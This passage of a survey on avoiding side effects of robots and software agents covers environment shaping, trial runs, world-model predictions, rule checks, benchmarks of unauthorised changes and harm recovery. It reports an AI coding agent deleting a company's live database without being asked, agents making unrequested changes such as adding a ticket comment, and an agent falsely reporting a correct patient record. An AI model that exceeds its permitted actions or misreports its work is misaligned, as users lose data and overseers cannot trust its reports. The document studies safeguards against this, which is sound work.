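| Apples to harvest, with no instruction | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Train needs a battery, with no instruction | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the second test, the robot with a penalty for change broke the train at once to stop its position from changing. In the battery test, both penalties treated a new battery as unwanted interference, whereas the robot that inferred preferences learned that Alice wanted the train to keep running. Inferring preferences has an advantage here over penalising all change, but Shah and colleagues point out that the robot may start doing jobs it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

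The last test shows the method's main weakness. Alice never had a reason to go near the vase, so the robot could learn nothing about her wishes from its survival. The robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes would have crossed it. The corridor in the robot's house poses the same problem. The owner can walk past the vase safely but the robot is too wide to do so, and the vase would have survived whether or not the owner cared about it.

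Shah and colleagues also assume that the robot knows how the world works and that someone has written the list of features by hand. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the initial state as a kind of human feedback and gives it the same mathematical form as other kinds, such as rewards and punishments, so it should be possible to combine them. A robot could then make a first guess from the state of the house and use corrections to improve that guess.

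### When the robot has no feature for the damage

People can try to supply a feature that the model lacks. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people edit the features in a robot arm's model by correcting the arm in ordinary language. With real users, the method had learned what each person wanted by the end of a series of corrections. The rival methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features, which suggests that adding a feature for every correction isn't enough.

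Asking about one feature can also make people neglect others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot tells the user which feature it doesn't understand and asks for a demonstration of it. In a user study with twelve people, when participants concentrated on the feature the robot had named, their demonstrations became less consistent on the rest. In a task involving a laptop, the spread on the other features grew by between 1.1 and 2.1 times. A robot that learned from such demonstrations might protect the laptop but take less care with the coffee.

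Both methods depend on a person who can connect the damage to a feature and describe it. If a cleaning robot's detergent slowly dulls a wooden floor, the owner may notice only months later and blame the sunlight, and corrections won't help until someone works out the cause.

### Changing the room instead of the robot

People can sometimes prevent damage without teaching the robot anything. The owner of the rug could cover it with a protective sheet, and the robot could keep pushing its box across. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) call this environment shaping in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. Sikes and colleagues redesigned the greenhouse to prevent surprises, whereas environment shaping is meant to prevent damage that the robot's model can't represent.

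The robot plans its task and shows the user some sample runs. If these would cause more damage than the user will tolerate, the user picks the modification ω with the highest value of

(reduction in side-effect penalty) − (cost of ω)

The robot then plans again in the altered room. If it can no longer do its job within the agreed slack, the user undoes the modification and tries another. Suppose the robot crosses four squares of a 12-square rug, at a penalty of 5 each. In the experiments, covering a rug with a sheet cost 0.2 per square of rug, and removing it cost 0.4 per square. The sheet therefore has a net benefit of 20 − 2.4 = 17.6, and removal has one of 20 − 4.8 = 15.2. A sheet doesn't affect the robot's route, so it requires no slack, and it works even when a rug covers the whole floor.

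In simulation, a program playing the user chose from 24 modifications to the box-pushing room. It found one that prevented all the damage after seeing at most five sample runs. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) compared shaping the environment with giving feedback when the robot's model lacked the relevant feature, and only shaping worked. One modification can also serve many robots. In tests with up to 300 simulated cars, changes such as filling potholes or lowering speed limits substantially reduced total damage. People would otherwise have had to supervise and correct each car separately.

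Would real users go to the trouble? Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people online and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two examples.

| Response | Household robot that sprays the wall | Self-driving car on potholes |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% | 87.8% |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust might fall if the problem continued | 34.4% | 42.8% |
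| Would modify the surroundings or car | 74.5% | 92.5% |
| Of those, would pay for it | 64.4% ($10 sheet) | 62.0% ($50 sensor) |

The trust figures cover the whole driving example, which also included hard braking at stop signs. Only 57.2 per cent of respondents would tolerate the braking. People were answering questions about imaginary machines, and saying in a survey that they would buy a sheet is easier than covering a floor every week. Still, the answers suggest that many people would put up with a mild side effect for a while if they could reduce it.

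Shaping can have side effects of its own, since a barrier that keeps the robot off the rug may also get in the way of the owner or another robot. The method doesn't account for this. A permanent change may also hinder the robot's later jobs. The user has to predict from a few sample runs what the robot will do, and must recognise the damage those runs would cause.

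## Checking what a software agent is about to change

On 24 April 2026, an AI programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned a staging environment, a separate version of a system that developers use for testing. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Rental firms temporarily lost three months of bookings. Some couldn't find records for customers arriving to pick up their cars, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*.

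Nobody had asked for the deletion. When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login details. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted, but Railway, the company that hosted the database, confirms the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab says the agent used an access token that covered the customer's whole account. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately, whereas its website would have given the customer 48 hours to cancel. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

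The deletion resembles the accident that Weld and Etzioni imagined for their disk-cleaning agent. A program can copy a folder or a database, run a command on the copy and list exactly what changed, which a household robot can't do with the vase. Developers now use three kinds of check on an agent's actions.

| Check | Input | Output | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | The action and a copy of the current state | The changes the action made to the copy | Some effects occur outside the copy |
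| World model | The action and a description of the current state | The changes the model expects | The model misses a change, or the agent misuses the prediction |
| Symbolic rules | The action and recorded facts about the state | Permission or refusal | The rules or the record leave out a fact that matters |

### Separating requested changes from the rest

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid. A trigger in the database, which is a stored instruction that runs automatically when certain records change, also adds a notification. The agent's command doesn't mention notifications, so nobody could find the extra change by reading the command, but a program can find it by comparing the database before and after.

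| Record | Before | After | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of invoice 4711 | Pending | Paid | Yes |
| Notifications about invoice 4711 | 0 | 1 | No |

Let A be the list of approved changes and E the list of changes that actually happened. Two subtractions sort them:

- E \ A contains the unrequested changes, here the notification.
- A \ E contains the requested changes that didn't happen, here none.

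The first list is close to what Klassen and colleagues define as side effects, but a trial run doesn't need a model's add and delete lists, because the database itself computes the effects.

The EffectMatch program runs the command inside a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. If E and A are identical, the program makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it cancels all of them, so the invoice stays pending and the notification disappears. It also records the rejection, which stops later jobs from treating the invoice as paid.

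In one test, researchers ran EffectMatch on twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks and deliberately introduced faults such as missing updates and altered values. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and stopped all 117 runs that would have left the wrong result. A common safeguard, which cancels changes only when a tool reports an error, let all 117 through.

These results depend on someone writing A correctly. Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved changes for these twelve tasks by hand from the request, the initial state and the business rules. For a larger test of 206 tasks, they used the saved results of correct runs, which a real user wouldn't have in advance. They don't let the agent write A, because a mistaken agent would approve its own mistake. Like TurnTrout's whitelist, A blocks harmless changes that nobody thought to allow.

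### Running a command before approving it

A person who asks a programming agent to tidy up a project doesn't supply a list of approved changes. Something else has to judge whether the changes fit the request. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper for this purpose. It handles each command in five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which runs in an isolated container.
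2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report. In one case, 165 kilobytes became 3.4.
4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

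Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files, and the agent proposes the standard command "make clean". A file in the project determines what this command deletes. In one of the paper's two workspaces, it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. Because the command is identical in both, a judge that sees only the command must allow both or block both.

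Wu and colleagues built a test for this problem from 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but the command ran a destructive tool in one and a harmless tool in the other. Caper let harm through in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 per cent for six existing systems, and it blocked only 1.0 per cent of the harmless tasks. On SABER, another set of 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of runs with Caper and at least 14.8 per cent with the others.

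Giving the judge predicted effects instead of observed ones also reduced harm, but only observed effects reduced the number of harmless commands blocked. So when a trial run is possible, it is better than a prediction.

Caper records which files a command reads because comparing the states before and after the command wouldn't reveal this. If an agent displays the contents of a password file, it exposes the passwords without changing any file.

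### Predicting the result with a world model

An agent often can't copy the system it is using, such as an airline's booking website, but it can use a world model to predict what each click will do. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes earlier models that predicted the next state of a web page or phone screen to help agents finish their tasks. *SeerGuard* uses such predictions for safety on phones, and also checks the user's instruction for harmful requests. *SafePred* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that operate computers, and tries to predict long-term risks as well as immediate ones. *SafePred*'s failures came from faulty reasoning and from gaps in its written safety rules.

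*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach by comparing three versions of an agent. The first had no predictions, the second could choose to consult them, and the third had to revise any action that the world model predicted would be unsafe. The table shows results for office-style computer tasks, where both scores run from 0 to 100.

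| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional predictions | Safety, predictions can block | Completion, none → blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

Optional predictions made two of the four agents less safe. Blocking made all four safer on these tasks, but used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as working without predictions. On simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs that Zhao and colleagues could confirm as both successful and safe from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three agents.

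The predictions were also less reliable than their overall accuracy suggested. Most actions were harmless, so a fairly accurate model could still miss many of the risky ones, and safety predictions got much worse further into the future. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the content of the predictions, perhaps because the agents benefited partly from having to stop and reconsider, whatever the prediction was.

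Better predictions won't help much if agents use them poorly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested nine models that could simulate an action before taking it. In the tasks that required acting, such as box-pushing puzzles and moving objects with a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Even so, most models did worse on average with access to it. Across all the experiments, which included questions about images, some models used the simulator in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Agents misused about 15 per cent of the simulated results, and performance fell by up to 5 per cent when simulation was available or compulsory.

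Qian and colleagues trace the problem to the agents' decisions about when to simulate, how to read the result and what to do with it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this. But the study is a good reason to run every command in advance, whether or not the agent asks, and leave the verdict to a separate judge, as Caper does.

Developers can also train an agent to predict what it will observe after each action, in the hope that it will then act more sensibly. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, audited this kind of training in September 2026. They trained one version of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the true next observation. They trained a second to predict an observation taken from some other moment, and rewarded a third at random. These are the results, in per cent, for household tasks in ALFWorld,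 a simulated house described in text:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Random rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

The model trained on mismatched observations became three times as successful but much worse at predicting what its actions would do. Across the paper's three comparisons, mismatched training lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points relative to training on true observations, but kept much of the gain in success. True observations gave the best single-attempt results in this setting, but not when the agent had to write its actions without a list of options. Che and colleagues found that all the trained models compared more possible actions before choosing,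 which may explain much of the improvement. Developers therefore can't infer from a higher success rate that an agent has learned to foresee side effects. They have to test its predictions separately, preferably on changes unrelated to the task.

### Rules about recorded facts

Symbolic checks take little compute, behave predictably, and suit harms that someone can describe in advance. A rule might forbid deleting any storage that belongs to a live system. The deletion request at PocketOS specified the storage volume, so a program could have checked this rule without predicting anything, if the record showed which volumes were live. Abdelwahab points out that programming interfaces may treat live and test systems alike, and that agents often fail to distinguish them. Access rights are also rules of this kind. Railway already offered tokens restricted to one environment of one project, and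 a token restricted to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion.

A rule has to be checked against current facts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) describes an agent that finds a set of data marked as valid and plans to put it into use, but somebody else changes the record before the agent acts. A simple safeguard blocks the action if the record's version number has changed, even if the change was only a routine audit note. A better safeguard checks at the moment of writing whether the data is still valid, so it stops the agent after a failed validation but not after an audit note. In STRIPS terms, it tests the action's preconditions against the state in which the action will run, not the state in which the agent made its plan.

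Rules that check only the command miss any changes it sets off. Zhang and colleagues compared EffectMatch with a rule that checked which database tables a command was about to change. The rule stopped all nine commands that openly made an unapproved change, but missed all 27 cases in which the command looked correct and a trigger added, removed or altered something. The same kind of rule can catch these changes if a program does a trial run and applies the rule to the resulting state, as it would a dont-disturb rule.

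The trial run therefore complements the rules. It finds effects that nobody wrote into a model, and the rules quickly identify which of them are unacceptable. A language model is still useful for changes that no rule covers, as in Caper, but its output is harder to predict.

### Benchmarks that count unrequested changes

Several software-agent tests that appeared in 2026 include a hidden list of wishes, which planning benchmarks lack. The test designers list in advance the changes each task permits, withhold the list from the agent, and use it to score the final state.

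*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes a task to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent fails if it marks only four of them, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message. *Agent-Diff* (2026) gives an agent no points for a task if the agent makes any change outside the specification, however much of the work it finished. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares databases in the same way across 507 business cases, and its checks catch duplicate records as well as changes to unrelated ones.

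*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores whether an agent completes its task separately from whether it makes unauthorised changes. It tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change an agent made with the changes the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint. Four of the models sent the reply, so they would have passed a test of task success alone, but they also added an unrequested comment to a related support ticket.

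Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of successful ones. The second figure is inflated, because 45 of the tasks had deliberately ambiguous instructions and counted as successful whatever the agent did. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent completes a clear task but also does something extra. With ambiguous instructions, agents changed something without asking first in 38.8 per cent of runs.

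Models with similar task success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 88.1 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6 per cent, but their rates of unauthorised changes were 7.5 and 23.9 per cent respectively. More capable models have since appeared, so the gap between completing tasks and avoiding unauthorised changes is more informative than the individual scores.

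These numbers measure whether the user authorised a change, not whether it did harm, and a helpful colleague might well have added that ticket comment. When three people judged 106 possible changes, they reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 92.3 per cent of the time.

A failed run can also leave damage behind. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, tested agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, including dental and hospital record systems, and compared files and databases before and after each run. These are the results, in per cent, for instructions written by experts:

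| Agent | Finished correctly | Failed without damage | Left a wrong result or unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1 | 85.7 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 35.7 |

GPT-5.4 caused no damage because it did almost nothing. A clinic would get little use from it but might still prefer it to Kimi, since staff can repeat a failed job more easily than they can find and correct a bad patient record. In one run, an agent reported that it had added a new patient, but it had saved the wrong insurance number. Each agent attempted each task once, so a single run accounts for 3.6 percentage points and small differences between agents are unreliable.

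Designers can compare databases only if they control the system. On an ordinary website, a checker may have only screenshots of what the agent did. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds a separate review of the whole run to look for side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. A scoring guide alone isn't enough, because it can't list every way a task may go wrong.

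### Undoing and repairing changes

Repairs are easiest when the system's designers have prepared for them. Caper restores a snapshot, EffectMatch cancels a transaction, and Railway waits 48 hours before it deletes anything permanently. Railway also lets users review a list of changes and discard some before any take effect. An undo feature has to cover everything that the action touches. At PocketOS, the deletion also made the backups appear to be gone, so Railway now delays deleting backups too.

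*Cordon* (2026) notes that an early check on an agent's changes can prevent damage but has little information about what the agent is doing, while a late check has more but may come after something irreversible. *Cordon* holds back the effects of a whole task until one final decision. This would help with steps that look harmless on their own, such as copying a customer list into a report and then preparing to email the report to a supplier.

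If no snapshot exists, the agent has to work out a repair, and people may disagree about what a good one is. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Li, CH-Wang and colleagues studied what people want in this situation. They had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming experience compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers drew eight criteria from these explanations: how thorough a plan is, how well it targets the problem, how likely it is to work, how quick it is, whether it prevents a repeat, whether it causes new harm, how well it keeps people informed and how far it respects the user's choices.

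In a larger round of 1,130 comparisons, people tended to prefer quick plans aimed at the immediate problem, even if they were less thorough. After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, that would suggest restoring the database first and reviewing every access token later. Preferences varied with the setting and between people. Keeping people informed mattered more in scenarios about mental health support. On 130 pairs that two people judged independently, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A repair that suits most people may therefore be wrong for the person whose files are missing, which is a reason to ask that person when time allows.

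Li and colleagues trained a model on these judgements to choose among an agent's recovery plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin after something has gone wrong, such as the loss of a file or the exposure of personal data. Human judges rated the resulting recoveries 120 Elo points above those of the unaided agent and 45 above those of an agent that used only the written criteria. Under the usual Elo formula, a 120-point lead means people would prefer the model's choice about two times in three. The method starts only after the harm has been detected, and the study assumes perfect detection. An agent that doesn't notice the damage may make it worse. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help.

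### Effects that leave the recorded state

Actions that affect people outside the workspace have to be checked before the agent takes them, because restoring a snapshot cannot unsend a message. An agent that messages the wrong customer can send a correction, but the customer may already have read the first message. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorised changes included at least one that was visible outside the workspace, such as an email to a client.

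Caper keeps the network off during the trial run. It reports when a command tries to make a connection and which files the command had read beforehand, so the judge can see an attempted transfer before any data leaves. But it can't show how the other computer would have responded. For instance, someone who tests a command that orders a replacement part will learn that the command contacts the supplier, but not whether the supplier would have shipped two.

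For services it can't run inside a transaction, EffectMatch restricts what the agent may send and then looks for evidence of what happened. It classifies the result as matching the approval, differing from it or unknown. Suppose the agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent may pay twice if it retries, or record a payment that never arrived if it carries on. EffectMatch marks the result as unknown and blocks both the retry and any work that depends on the payment until someone resolves the matter.

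Asking first also helps, but it makes agents less likely to achieve the goal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested an instruction to stop and ask before sending anything outside the workspace or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, this reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models. For GPT-5.4, the share of runs with an unauthorised change visible to outsiders fell from 12.2 per cent to zero. The models achieved the goal less often, by 13 to 17 percentage points. An instruction to list all intended changes before making them lowered that rate by only 1.7 to 6.9 points, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes in only one of the three models. A model may also fail to follow either instruction. A mail program can instead hold every outgoing message until the user confirms it, whether or not the model complies. This still depends on the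 user reading the message, and people who approve many requests may stop looking closely.
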